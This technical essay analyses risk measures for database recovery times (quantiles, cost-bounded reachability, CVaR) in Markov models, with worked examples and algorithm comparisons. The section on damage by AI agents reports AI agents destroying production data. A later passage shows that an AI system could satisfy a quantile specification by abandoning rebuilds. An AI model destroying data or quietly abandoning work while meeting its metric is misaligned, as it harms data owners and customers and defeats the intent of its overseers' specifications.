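A record that includes only finished recoveries leaves out many of the longest ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 database incidents under Plan A, spread evenly over a year, and examines the record at the end of that year. About 100 incidents have led to a rebuild, and about 84 of those are still in progress. The other 16 took only 114 days on average, because only short rebuilds could finish before the year ended.

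The average over all closed incidents is then 1.2 days, although the true expected recovery time is 11 days. Including each open rebuild at its current length raises the average to only 2.6 days. A longer record would reduce the error, since more of the slow rebuilds would have time to finish.

The insurer can do better by recording each open case as having lasted at least a certain time. The 100 rebuilds have been under way for a total of about 16,200 days, and 16 of them have finished. Dividing 16 by 16,200 gives a daily chance of finishing of about 0.001, which is correct. But this calculation works only because the chance of finishing is constant in Plan A. If the chance falls over time, as it does for power lines, the early months of a repair are a poor guide to the later years.

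Published records often lack the open cases that this correction requires. FireHydrant's *Learn from 50,000 incidents with the first Incident Benchmark Report* uses incidents that companies declared, managed and resolved on its platform between 2019 and 2022, so it omits unresolved ones. The gap can be large in other fields. According to a 2026 security report that the National Law Review describes, organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025. An unfixed vulnerability may not have harmed anyone yet, but an average repair time based on the fixed ones would leave out almost three quarters of the cases.

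### How few of the worst cases anyone has seen

The longest recoveries have the greatest effect on the mean, but any record contains only a few. In a year with 400 line outages, a single outage of 69 days adds about 250 minutes to the average. Whether a given year includes such an outage is mostly luck, so a run of good years can make the mean look low and stable.

The longest recovery on record is also a poor guide to the longest one possible. If outage durations follow a power law with an exponent of 0.84, an outage that breaks the record has a 56% chance of lasting more than twice as long as the previous record. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, think their data probably do not include the costliest possible blackout. At one utility, the worst recorded event cost $5,063 per customer, while a total blackout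 lasting a month would cost about $275,000 per customer by the same method. The data contain nothing between those two figures, so estimates of the mean depend on how the modeller extends the tail. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that value-at-risk is still usable for these costs but CVaR, which averages the worst cases, is not.

Analysts sometimes remove the worst cases on purpose. Utilities usually exclude days with major events from their standard reliability figures, because the totals would otherwise jump from year to year. This makes sense for tracking routine maintenance, but it removes the cases that a tail-risk bound is meant to cover. The Cloudflare analysis leaves out all billing problems, which included the four longest incidents in the company's published history, lasting 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. Adding the 223-day incident to the remaining 591 would raise the average duration by nine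 hours.

### Damage by AI agents

Records of AI agents destroying data cover individual cases but don't provide a distribution of recovery times. The course platform got its data back after about 24 hours, and PocketOS after two days.

Two recovery times are too few to show the shape of a tail. If every such incident followed Plan A, two in a row would avoid a rebuild 98% of the time, so we would expect to see two quick recoveries even if one incident in a hundred took years. The cases are also not a random sample. They became public because an owner chose to write about the loss or journalists found it newsworthy, and a recovery time is available only if the recovery has ended. If support staff had not found the course platform's snapshot, that incident might have had no recovery time to record.

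## What does a probability of recovering within a budget guarantee?

If a company can survive 30 days without its database but not 60, an average recovery time is of little use to it. The company needs to know how likely the database is to be back within 30 days. A bound on cost-bounded reachability sets a minimum for this probability:

P≥0.99 [F recovered with cost ≤ 30].

Both plans satisfy this requirement. Plan B always finishes in 15 days, and Plan A finishes within 30 days with probability

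1 − 0.01 · 0.999^29 = 0.9903,

which is only just enough. Still, this is much sharper than a 12-day limit on the expected cost, which ensured the same probability only within 1,200 days.

A comfortable average can also hide a missed target. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, describe an airport that wants 99.999% of passengers to clear security within 30 minutes. The standard check takes 20 minutes. One passenger in ten goes through an extended check, which takes 25 minutes plus 5 for each repeated screening, and the chance of each further repeat is 0.2. The average is about 21 minutes, but anyone with two or more repeats misses the limit. That is a fraction of 0.1 · 0.2² = 0.004, or 0.4% of all passengers. (The paper puts it at 0.004%, apparently because the fraction slipped through as a percentage.)

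### The same requirement, solved for the budget

A quantile query fixes the probability and asks for the smallest budget that achieves it. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, brought such queries into model checking after colleagues who work on operating systems asked for them. In the notation above, a question mark replaces the budget:

P≥0.99 [F recovered with cost ≤ ?].

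The 99% quantile of recovery time is at most 30 days exactly when the probability of recovering within 30 days is at least 99%. A limit on a quantile is therefore the same requirement as a limit on cost-bounded reachability. The only difference is whether the tool reports a number of days or a probability.

For Plan A, the quantile at level p is the smallest c for which 0.01 · 0.999^(c − 1) is at most 1 − p. The table also covers the version of Plan A in which one database in 10,000 is lost for good.

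| Level | Plan A, in days | Plan A with lost cases, in days | Plan B, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 99.01% | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 99.1% | 107 | 108 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 2,303 | 2,398 | 15 |
| 99.98% | 3,912 | 4,594 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 4,604 | infinite | 15 |

Plan A's quantile is one day at the 99% level and more than six years at 99.9%. Plan A has the smaller quantile up to a level of about 99.013%, and Plan B does soon after that. Someone choosing between 99% and 99.9% is therefore also choosing the plan, and may not notice because both levels sound strict.

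The jump occurs at 99% because the restore works 99% of the time. An error in that rate affects the quantile as much as a change of level does. If the restore worked 98.9% of the time, Plan A's 99% quantile would be 97 days instead of one, while its expected cost would rise only from 11 days to 12. It is therefore worth computing the quantile at several nearby levels before relying on any of them.

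Permanent losses make an expected cost infinite, but a quantile can remain finite. Let q be the highest probability of ever recovering that any policy achieves. Ummels and Baier prove that the best quantile is finite at every level below q and infinite at every level above it. At exactly q, it is either infinite or at most the number of states times the largest step cost. With lost cases, q for Plan A is 0.9999, and the quantile at that level is infinite because the rebuild can take arbitrarily long. Quantiles below that level can still rank plans that sometimes lose the database.

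Recovering the database with 99.9% probability requires a budget of 15 days if the company can choose its plan, and 2,303 days if the guarantee must hold whichever plan it follows.

### Why the policy must track its spending

When the goal is to finish a repair within a fixed budget, the best action can depend on how much of the budget the repair has already used. This is not the case when the goal is to minimize expected cost. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give a small example that also fits a repair with a budget of five days. Diagnosis takes one day or three, with equal probability. The company then chooses between a steady method, which takes three days, and a risky one, which is equally likely to take one day or six.

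If the company always uses the steady method, or always uses the risky one, it stays within budget with probability 1/2. If it uses the steady method after a short diagnosis and the risky method after a long one, that probability rises to 3/4.

After a long diagnosis, the steady method is certain to overrun the budget by a day. The risky method has an even chance of finishing within the budget, but it overruns by four days when it fails, and its expected length is 3.5 days instead of 3. The risky method is still optimal if the goal is to maximize the probability of recovering within the budget. This goal often favors such gambles when a repair is running late.

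### Counting down the budget

The standard computation adds the remaining budget to the state. Let v(s, b) be the highest probability of recovering from state s with b units left. It is 0 when b is negative and 1 in a recovered state with b at 0 or more. Elsewhere,

v(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, t) · v(t, b − c(s, a)).

Under Plan A, a company with 29 days left for a rebuild finishes in time with probability 1 − 0.999^29 = 0.0286. The chance of success from the start is then 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.0286 = 0.9903, as before.

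One way to solve these equations is to unfold the model by making a separate copy of every state for each remaining budget. This turns the budget question into an ordinary question about reaching a goal. As Haase and Kiefer note, there is no need to distinguish costs above the budget, so one more copy covers every overrun and the unfolded model is finite.

The expanded model can still be very large. A budget of 30 days needs 32 copies of the original model, but a budget of $50,000 counted in cents needs five million. Counting in hundreds of dollars reduces this to about 500. If the modeller rounds every step's cost up, the result remains safe because rounding can only overstate the cost, but an acceptable plan may then fail the check.

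The alternative is to solve a sequence of small problems, one for each remaining budget and each the size of the original model. No step increases the budget, so the answers for b units depend only on the answers for b or fewer, and a tool can start at zero and work upwards. Hensel and colleagues report that Storm does this, and that it takes much less memory than unfolding and is often faster. Small errors can add up, so a final error of at most ε requires each of the b + 1 problems to be accurate to ε/(b + 1). The run also produces the answers for every smaller budget, so the specification's author can plot probability against budget without further computation.

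### Searching for the quantile

To find a quantile, a tool can raise the budget one unit at a time until the probability reaches the required level. Ummels and Baier do this with linear programs that have one variable for each combination of state and remaining budget. This search would never end if no budget were enough, so their algorithm first computes q, the limit that the probability approaches as the budget grows, in polynomial time. If the required level is below q, a formula gives a budget that is large enough.

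Haase and Kiefer use a similar formula to set the upper end of a binary search. For Plan A at the 99.9% level, the formula gives about 21 billion days, far above the 2,303 days that the search finds. Each check halves the range, so the search needs at most 35 checks.

For a Markov chain, each check can also skip days instead of computing them one by one. The second hundred days obey the same rules as the first, so the probabilities of where the chain will be after 200 days can be computed from those for 100 days. About a dozen such doublings cover all 2,303 days. This shortcut is not available in an MDP, because the best action may depend on how many days remain in the budget.

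At the 100% level, the budget must cover the worst case, so it depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Ummels and Baier find the smallest such budget in polynomial time by working outwards from the recovered states in order of the budget each state needs, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths. For the database, that budget is 15 days, under Plan B, while Plan A has no finite worst case.

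### Limits on days and money together

Suppose that a day of rebuilding costs $500, that the restore is free, and that Plan B costs $1,000 a day. The specification allows 30 days and $10,000. It can attach a single probability to both limits:

P≥0.99 [F recovered with days ≤ 30 and dollars ≤ 10,000].

Plan A satisfies this. It meets both limits if a rebuild takes no more than 20 days, which has a probability of 99.02%. Plan B always fails because it costs $15,000.

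The specification can instead give each limit its own required probability. Two separate 99% requirements are weaker than the joint one because they guarantee only a 98% chance of meeting both limits. The 1% of incidents that take too long may not be the 1% that cost too much. Separate requirements can also be impossible to meet together. If the company needs a 99.9% chance of finishing within 30 days and a 99% chance of spending at most $10,000, Plan B meets the first requirement and Plan A meets the second, but no policy meets both.

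In other cases, a company can meet the specification only by choosing between plans at random. Suppose the specification requires a 45% chance of recovery within one day and a 99.5% chance within 30 days. Plan A misses the 30-day requirement, and Plan B misses the one-day requirement. If the company tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it has a 49.5% chance of recovering within one day and a 99.51% chance within 30 days, which meets both requirements.

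The same algorithms can handle several budgets, with one counter for each. The numbers of copies multiply, so budgets of 30 days and $10,000, with money counted in steps of $100, need 32 · 102 = 3,264 copies of the model. For separate requirements, the running time is polynomial in the size of the unfolded model but exponential in the number of requirements. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) argues that this suits most applications, which have large models but few requirements. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) adds that the exponential factor disappears when the target sets are nested. A series of deadlines for the same repair meets this condition, because every recovery within one day is also a recovery within 30.

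### How hard the computation is in theory

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. A budget of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but requires a million copies of the model, so an algorithm that is fast for small budgets can still count as exponential.

Ummels and Baier's algorithm for MDPs takes exponential time. Their algorithm for chains uses a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the model's size and largest step cost. The remaining difficulty for chains comes from large step costs and from probabilities with too many digits to write out.

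Haase and Kiefer showed that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. For chains without cycles, checking a budget is complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether at least half of a huge number of possible computations succeed. PP contains NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely. For chains with cycles, they proved that polynomial memory is enough. If the condition on the cost may combine several inequalities, the problem is also at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a short arithmetic program produces a positive number. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey later placed the problem for chains in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built from PP, so it is probably easier than the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) has since lowered the upper bound for PosSLP too, with a proof written almost entirely by ChatGPT.

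MDPs are harder. Even without cycles, checking whether some policy meets a single budget is PSPACE-complete. Haase and Kiefer showed that with cycles the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the condition can combine several inequalities, such as a cost above 10 but at most 20, but they left the case of a single budget open. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) then proved that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given first action maximises the chance of reaching a goal within a given number of steps, a closely related problem whose complexity had been open since 1987. No polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can exist, even if P equals NP. The proof does not apply to models in which some policy is certain to recover, but Meggendorfer conjectures that quantiles are just as hard to compute in those models.

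All of this assumes that costs are never negative. Piribauer and Baier show that if payments received during the repair can reduce the total, computing quantiles is at least as hard as the unsolved Positivity problem, as is computing the conditional expectation. *Percentile Queries* proves that if there are also several budgets, no algorithm can handle every case.

The database model has only a handful of states, so making 32 copies of it is not a problem. The theory matters when the model is large and the budget is measured in fine units. In those cases, using a coarser unit is often the practical solution.

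### Beyond the budget, all overruns count the same

Requiring a 99% probability of recovery within 30 days limits how often recovery takes longer than that, but not how much longer it takes. Plan A would still meet the requirement if the average rebuild took 1,000 years, or if every failed restore permanently destroyed the database.

Meggendorfer gives an example of choosing between two actions by value-at-risk, here the 85% quantile. The action with the smaller quantile also has a bad branch, which is a long row of states. Adding states to this row makes the bad outcomes arbitrarily long, yet the action still ranks best by the quantile. Meggendorfer explains that this is because value-at-risk ignores the worst 15% of outcomes.

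The probability of recovering within 30 days may be the right measure of a company's own loss if it would be bankrupt on day 31, because nothing later makes its position worse. It is the wrong measure for the customers, whose records may stay missing for years after that.

The cases beyond a quantile also matter when risks are combined. Suppose three databases fail independently and the company uses Plan A for each. Each repair has a 99% quantile of one day, but a total budget of three days does not cover 99% of cases. The chance that at least one database needs a rebuild is almost 3%, which makes the 99% quantile of the total repair time about 1,100 days. Checking each system separately at the 99% level can therefore miss a company-wide risk well above 1%.

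### After an overrun, nothing is left to gain

Once a rebuild reaches day 31, v, the probability of meeting the 30-day limit, is 0 whether the company continues, stops, or deletes the records it has recovered so far. Using a single copy for all overruns keeps the unfolded model finite, but it also removes every difference between good and bad behaviour after the deadline.

The incentive can vanish even earlier. Abandoning every rebuild on the first morning lowers Plan A's probability of recovery within 30 days only from 99.03% to 99%, which still satisfies the requirement. This problem does not arise in Haase and Kiefer's results, because they assume that every policy is certain to reach the goal eventually. An AI system with other tasks waiting may well be able to give up, and even a small cost of continuing would then favour doing so.

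The usual reply is to add further requirements. If the specification also demands a 99.9% chance of recovery within a year, a rebuild still matters on day 31. Plan A has a 99.31% chance of recovering within a year, so it fails the new requirement, while Plan B passes. Because the deadlines are nested, the extra check takes little extra computation. But any finite list of deadlines has a last one, and after it passes, recovery again makes no difference to whether the specification is met. Requiring recovery with probability 1 and no deadline rules out giving up permanently, but it still permits a delay of any length.

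A second objective can account for what happens after the budget runs out. Meggendorfer pairs the probability of recovering within n steps with the expected remaining cost after n steps, counting runs that have already recovered as zero. For Plan A and n = 30, the pair is 99.03% and 9.7 days, because just under 1% of incidents are still open and each has an average of 1,000 days to go. After day 30, the company's actions affect only the remaining cost, so finding the best policy from then on is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

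Meggendorfer warns against minimizing the quantile first and then choosing the policy with the lowest remaining cost among those that achieve that minimum. That order restores the incentive to finish late repairs, but a policy with a quantile one day shorter would be chosen even if its remaining cost were enormous. A separate limit on the remaining cost avoids this. If the specification allows at most one day of expected cost after day 30, Plan A fails with 9.7 days and Plan B passes with none. Like any expected-cost bound, this limit also rules out every plan that might lose the database for good.

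## What does conditional value-at-risk add, and what does it cost to compute?

A limit on the remaining cost after day 30 gives a company a reason to finish late repairs, but it adds a second number to the specification. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over a stated worst share of outcomes, reflects both how often recovery is slow and how slow it is in those cases. Over the worst 5% of incidents, Plan A averages 201 days and Plan B averages 15.

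### Averaging the worst share

Out of 100 incidents under Plan A, one on average leads to a rebuild and takes 1,001 days in total, and the other 99 take one day each. The worst five are therefore the rebuild and four of the one-day restores:

(1,001 + 4 · 1) / 5 = 201 days.

The four restores belong in the average because the rebuild fills only one of the five places. In general, let t be the worst share and n the quantile, here the smallest budget that C exceeds with probability at most t. Then

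CVaR_t(C) = (1/t) · ( P(C > n) · E[C | C > n] + (t − P(C > n)) · n ).

The first term covers the outcomes above n, and the second fills up the rest of the share with outcomes of exactly n.

Many texts define CVaR more simply, as the average of C given that C is at least as large as the quantile. This definition is equivalent for continuous distributions, but not for Plan A. Plan A's 95% quantile is one day, and every recovery takes at least one day, so the simple definition gives the overall average of 11 days. Averaging only the outcomes above the quantile gives 1,001 days. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives an example with gains where the uncorrected formula's value falls as the worst share widens, even though widening it adds only better outcomes.

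With the boundary term included, CVaR (also called expected shortfall) changes continuously with the level, even where the quantile jumps, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

| Worst share | Plan A: quantile | Plan A: CVaR | Plan B: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 21 | 15 |
| 10% | 1 | 101 | 15 |
| 5% | 1 | 201 | 15 |
| 1% | 1 | 1,001 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 694 | 1,694 | 15 |
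| 0.1% | 2,303 | 3,302 | 15 |

By CVaR, Plan A is better only if the average covers more than about the worst 71% of incidents, so Plan B is better at any level a specification would normally use. CVaR is also less sensitive to small errors in the model. If the restore worked 98.9% of the time instead of 99%, Plan A's 99% quantile would jump from 1 day to 97, but its CVaR over the worst 1% would rise only from 1,001 days to 1,096.

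### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that avoids the boundary problem altogether:

CVaR_t(C) = min over w of [ w + E[(C − w)⁺] / t ],

where (C − w)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds w, or zero if it does not.

You can think of w as a reserve of days that the company sets aside for every incident. Each day beyond the reserve counts 1/t times as much as a reserved day, or 20 times as much if t is 5%. For Plan A, a reserve of zero gives a total of 11/0.05 = 220. A reserve of one day gives 1 + 10/0.05 = 201, two days give 201.8, and 100 days give 281. Adding a day to the reserve adds 1 to the total and removes P(C > w)/t, so a larger reserve lowers the total until P(C > w) has fallen to t, which happens at the quantile.

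CVaR is the minimum over all reserves w, so any single w gives an upper bound on it. A verifier can therefore prove a limit on CVaR without finding the quantile. For example, Plan A's expected remaining cost after day 30 is 9.7 days, so its CVaR over the worst 5% is at most 30 + 9.7/0.05 = 224 days.

### Which share does the level name?

The level of a CVaR means different things in different papers. In *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), α is the share of worst outcomes that are averaged, so a smaller α is more cautious. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses the same formula but calls α a confidence level, a term that usually means a figure such as 95%. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by 1 − φ, so the share of worst outcomes is 1 − φ, where φ is the level.

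The difference can change whether a plan passes. Suppose a specification limits "CVaR at level 0.95" to 12 days, meaning the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Plan A fails, with a CVaR of 201 days. But a tool that averages over the worst 95% computes 1 + 10/0.95 = 11.5 days and passes it.

Confusing sign conventions can cause a similar mistake. Many reinforcement learning papers work with gains, where the lowest values are the worst outcomes, so applying the cost formula to gains averages the best outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, point out a published method that does this. A specification should therefore state "the average cost over the worst 5% of incidents".

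### Computing CVaR for a Markov chain

Meggendorfer reduces the computation to two quantities that model checkers already handle. Let each step cost one unit, let p_n(s) be the probability that the chain is in state s after n steps, and let e(s) be the expected cost of recovering from s. The expected cost still to come after step n is

E_n = Σ p_n(s) · e(s),

with recovered states contributing zero. If n is the quantile for the worst share t, then

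CVaR_t(C) = n + E_n/t.

To prove this, write N for P(C > n). E_n averages over all runs, including those that have already recovered, so an unrecovered run has an average of E_n/N still to go, and E[C | C > n] = n + E_n/N. Putting this into the definition gives

(1/t) · ( N · n + E_n + t · n − N · n ) = n + E_n/t.

Under Plan A, the quantile for the worst 5% is one day. After that day, 1% of incidents are still open and take an average of 1,000 more days to resolve, so E_1 is 10 and CVaR is 1 + 10/0.05 = 201 days. For the worst 1%, CVaR is 1 + 10/0.01 = 1,001 days. Plan B has a quantile of 15 days and no incidents open after that, so its CVaR is 15 days.

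A tool solves the linear equations for e(s) once, then steps the chain forward until at most a share t of runs is unrecovered. The doubling method that speeds up quantile searches also works here. If a single step can cost more than one unit, a run may jump past n, and E_n must then include the part of that step's cost beyond n.

### A second reading: errors in the model

The 201 days are also an ordinary expectation in a changed model. Imagine an opponent who may alter the probability of every possible run, provided that no run becomes more than 1/t times as likely as before and the probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the highest expected cost that the opponent can bring about. (Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states this for gains, where the opponent looks for the lowest expectation.)

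With t at 5%, the factor is 20. The opponent raises the chance of a rebuild from 1% to 20%, which gives

0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1,001 = 201 days.

With t at 1% the factor is 100, so the opponent can make a rebuild certain, and the result is 1,001 days.

CVaR thus offers some protection against a wrong model. If restores really fail in up to 20% of incidents, and rebuilds go as the model predicts, the true expected recovery time is still at most 201 days. The protection has gaps, however. The opponent can only multiply probabilities, so a run with probability zero stays impossible, and a modeller who left out permanent loss gets no protection against it. Nor does the guarantee strictly cover a rebuild that finishes with probability 0.0005 per day instead of 0.001, because that error makes rebuilds lasting longer than about 20 years more than 20 times as likely. (The expected cost would in fact rise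 only to 21 days, far below 201.)

### Adding up risks

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions. For costs, they amount to the following:

- If one plan never costs more than another, its risk is no larger.
- A fixed extra cost raises the risk by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

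CVaR meets all four conditions, but the quantile fails the last one, subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche illustrate the failure with two bonds that never default together. If each has a 3% chance of losing its whole value V, and the worst share is 5%, each bond's quantile is zero. But the chance that one of the two defaults is 6%, so the quantile of the combined loss is V. CVaR is 0.6 · V for each bond and V for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.2 · V. The simple conditional average also fails subadditivity, because it is 0.03 · V for each bond and V for the pair.

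CVaR is subadditive because the opponent from the previous section can choose the worst probabilities for each cost when two costs are evaluated separately, but must use the same probabilities for both when they are added. The CVaR of the sum therefore cannot exceed the sum of the CVaRs.

Subadditivity matters for the company with three databases, where the 99% quantile was one day for each database but 1,100 days for the total. Each database's CVaR over the worst 1% is 1,001 days, so the CVaR of the total is at most 3,003 days, however the failures depend on each other. The total's CVaR is 3,003 days if all three repairs always take equally long, and about 2,100 days if they are independent. A specification can therefore divide a CVaR budget among several systems and check each one separately, as it can with an expected cost, although the sum of the CVaRs is only an upper bound on the CVaR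 of the total.

### Why the best policy needs memory

Suppose that diagnosing a fault takes one day in 96% of incidents and ten days in the other 4%. The company then chooses between a steady repair that takes four days and a quick attempt that takes either one day or six, with equal probability. The quick attempt is faster on average, at 3.5 days.

The company minimises CVaR over the worst 5% by choosing the steady repair after a short diagnosis and the quick attempt after a long one. This gives a CVaR of 11.8 days, compared with 12.2 days for always choosing either one. After a long diagnosis, every outcome falls within the worst 5%, so only the average matters. The rest of the worst 5% comes from the slowest incidents with a short diagnosis, where a six-day attempt raises CVaR more than a four-day repair. As with a fixed budget, the policy therefore has to depend on how much time has passed.

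The policy can need memory exponential in the size of the model. Meggendorfer takes the procedure whose stages must all succeed in one attempt, and adds a final choice between a safe option and a riskier one that is slightly faster on average. Successful runs reach this choice in batches, one per attempt. The choice makes no difference for early batches, because those runs finish before the quantile. The riskier option is better for late batches, so only the batch that straddles the quantile should take the safe option. If half of that batch falls in the worst share, that half averages k + 2 further steps under the safe option and 2k + 1 under the riskier one, where k is a parameter of the example. The policy therefore has to count until this batch arrives, which can take exponentially many steps.

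Once a run's cost has reached the quantile, the run belongs to the worst share. From then on, the best policy minimises the expected remaining cost, regardless of the run's history.

### Two algorithms for MDPs

Meggendorfer's linear program starts from a guess n for the quantile and unfolds the model for n steps, with a variable for the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. It requires the recovered share to reach 1 − t at step n and minimises E_n, where e(s) is now the lowest expected cost from s.

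The algorithm solves one such program for each n. CVaR is never below the quantile, so the algorithm can stop as soon as n exceeds the best CVaR found so far. For the database and the worst 5%, it finds a CVaR of 201 days at n = 1 and 15 days at n = 15, and then stops.

With a small change, the program can minimise expected cost subject to a limit on CVaR. If the limit is an average of 100 days over the worst 5% of cases, the company would choose Plan A with probability 0.43 and Plan B otherwise, for an expected recovery time of 13.3 days.

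Value iteration needs more than one number per state, because a state's CVaR cannot be computed from its successors' CVaRs at the same level. Under Plan A, the worst 5% of incidents include every run that enters the rebuild but only about 4% of the runs that recover on the first day. Meggendorfer therefore stores a trade-off set for each state and each number of steps n. The set contains the pairs (p, E) for which some policy recovers within n steps with probability at least p and leaves an expected cost of at most E after those n steps.

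At n = 14, for instance, Plan A achieves the pair (0.990, 9.87) and Plan B the pair (0, 1). Neither plan is better in both values, and choosing between them at random, with varying probabilities, gives the points on the line segment joining the two pairs. Each set of achievable pairs is a convex polygon, so a tool needs to store only its corners. The tool computes the set for n + 1 steps by averaging the successors' sets for n steps, weighted by the transition probabilities, and combining the results for all available actions. The best CVaR for this n is n + E/t, where E is the smallest value in the initial state's set with p at least 1 − t.

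Both algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The linear program can take this long because the best CVaR can be very large, but it runs in polynomial time when the best CVaR is polynomial in the size of the model. Meggendorfer conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

The problem is easier if the cost depends only on which final state the system reaches, for example when each possible settlement has a fixed price. Křetínský and Meggendorfer solve that case in polynomial time with a linear program. Even this case is NP-hard with CVaR limits on several quantities at once, such as days and dollars.

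### How large a model can be

Meggendorfer tested both algorithms on an ordinary desktop computer with 10 GB of memory available to the program, and set the worst share to 10%. In the grid models, a robot has to reach its charging station but must stand still whenever a wandering janitor comes close. The other two models are network protocols.

| Model | States | Lowest expected cost | Lowest CVaR | Linear program | Value iteration |
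|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| Wireless network | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | out of memory | 1 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | out of memory | 3 s |

Value iteration is the practical choice. For the two protocols, it took no longer than minimising the expected cost alone. For the widest grid, it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for minimising the expected cost alone, so the number of states appears to be a poor guide to the running time.

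All six models have short tails, with a CVaR at most 64% above the expected cost. By contrast, Plan A's CVaR over the worst 10% is 101 days, nine times its average. A long tail requires more rounds of value iteration because the algorithm has to continue until n passes the best CVaR. Meggendorfer tested this on another model, designed to be difficult, with worst shares as small as one in a million. CVaR rose steeply at the smallest shares, but the later rounds ran much faster because a single strategy had become best and most trade-off sets had shrunk to one point.

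### CVaR of the total, or of every step?

A company could instead apply CVaR afresh each day. The value of a state would then be today's cost plus the average value of tomorrow's state over the worst 5% of possibilities. This nested version has a Bellman equation with one number per state, and a memoryless policy is sufficient.

Nested CVaR measures something very different, though. On any day of a rebuild, the chance that the work continues is 99.9%, so the rebuild is still going in all of the worst 5% of possibilities for the next day. The same is true on every later day, so Plan A's nested CVaR is infinite, while its CVaR for the total is 201 days. Under the nested version, the opponent can multiply probabilities by 20 every day, instead of once for the whole run.

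The nested value also depends on when the company learns whether its safeguards have failed. Suppose that two independent safeguards each fail with probability 5%, and that a repair takes 100 extra days if both fail. Both fail with probability 0.25%, so the possible delay adds 0.0025 · 100/0.05 = 5 days to the CVaR of the total. If the company checks both safeguards at once, the nested value also rises by 5 days. If it checks one and then the other, the nested value rises by 100 days, although the distribution of the total is the same. Grand-Clément cites a theorem that, under fairly general assumptions, only two coherent measures avoid this dependence and still allow step-by-step computation: the expectation and the worst case.

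The CVaR of the total has the opposite drawback, because a company that recalculates midway may want to abandon its plan. In the diagnosis example, the best policy is to make the quick attempt after a long diagnosis. But if the company then considers only the worst 5% of outcomes from that point on, the quick attempt takes six days and the steady repair takes four. Switching to the steady repair would raise the CVaR of the total from 11.8 days to 12.2. A specification that limits the CVaR of the total should therefore fix the policy at the start.

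*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) argues for judging the total in this way. In its example, an agent can pay for protection at the outset. Paying lowers the average gain from 26 to 18.7, but the worst 10% of outcomes then average a gain of 7 instead of a loss of 100. For problems with a fixed number of steps, the paper's method plans with a coarse summary of the distribution, then computes the full distribution for each policy it finds. It also gives a bound on how far the best of these policies could be from the optimum.

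### A popular shortcut that fails

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a faster way to minimise the CVaR of the total cost. Their method adds the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state. At each step, the level changes according to how much of the worst share of outcomes follows each possible next state, and the policy picks the best action for each combination of state and level. The risk level is easier to divide into a grid than an accumulated cost with no upper limit, and many later papers adopted the idea.

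Hau and colleagues proved that the decomposition method can give wrong answers however fine the grid. In their counterexample, outcomes are gains and CVaR is the average of the worst 50% of them. A coin toss leads to one of two states. In the first, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 otherwise. The second state pays 10. Taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0, since the worst half of the outcomes are all zeros. Gambling gives −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4, which no policy achieves.

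Splitting CVaR by risk level is valid for a policy that does not depend on the level. The mistake is choosing the best action separately for each level, as if the level were a fact about the world like the state. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to levels that contradict each other. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of runs consists of every run through the first state, so the level there is 1. But at level 1, the method's policy would gamble instead of taking the certain 0.

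They also prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR when the quantity is a gain. For a recovery cost, the method can therefore understate the CVaR, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety specification. A user can detect the error by fixing the returned policy and computing the CVaR of the resulting Markov chain.

The method was also attractive because one policy was supposed to be optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand show that no algorithm of this kind can produce such a policy in general. In their example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend computing a separate policy for each level of interest.

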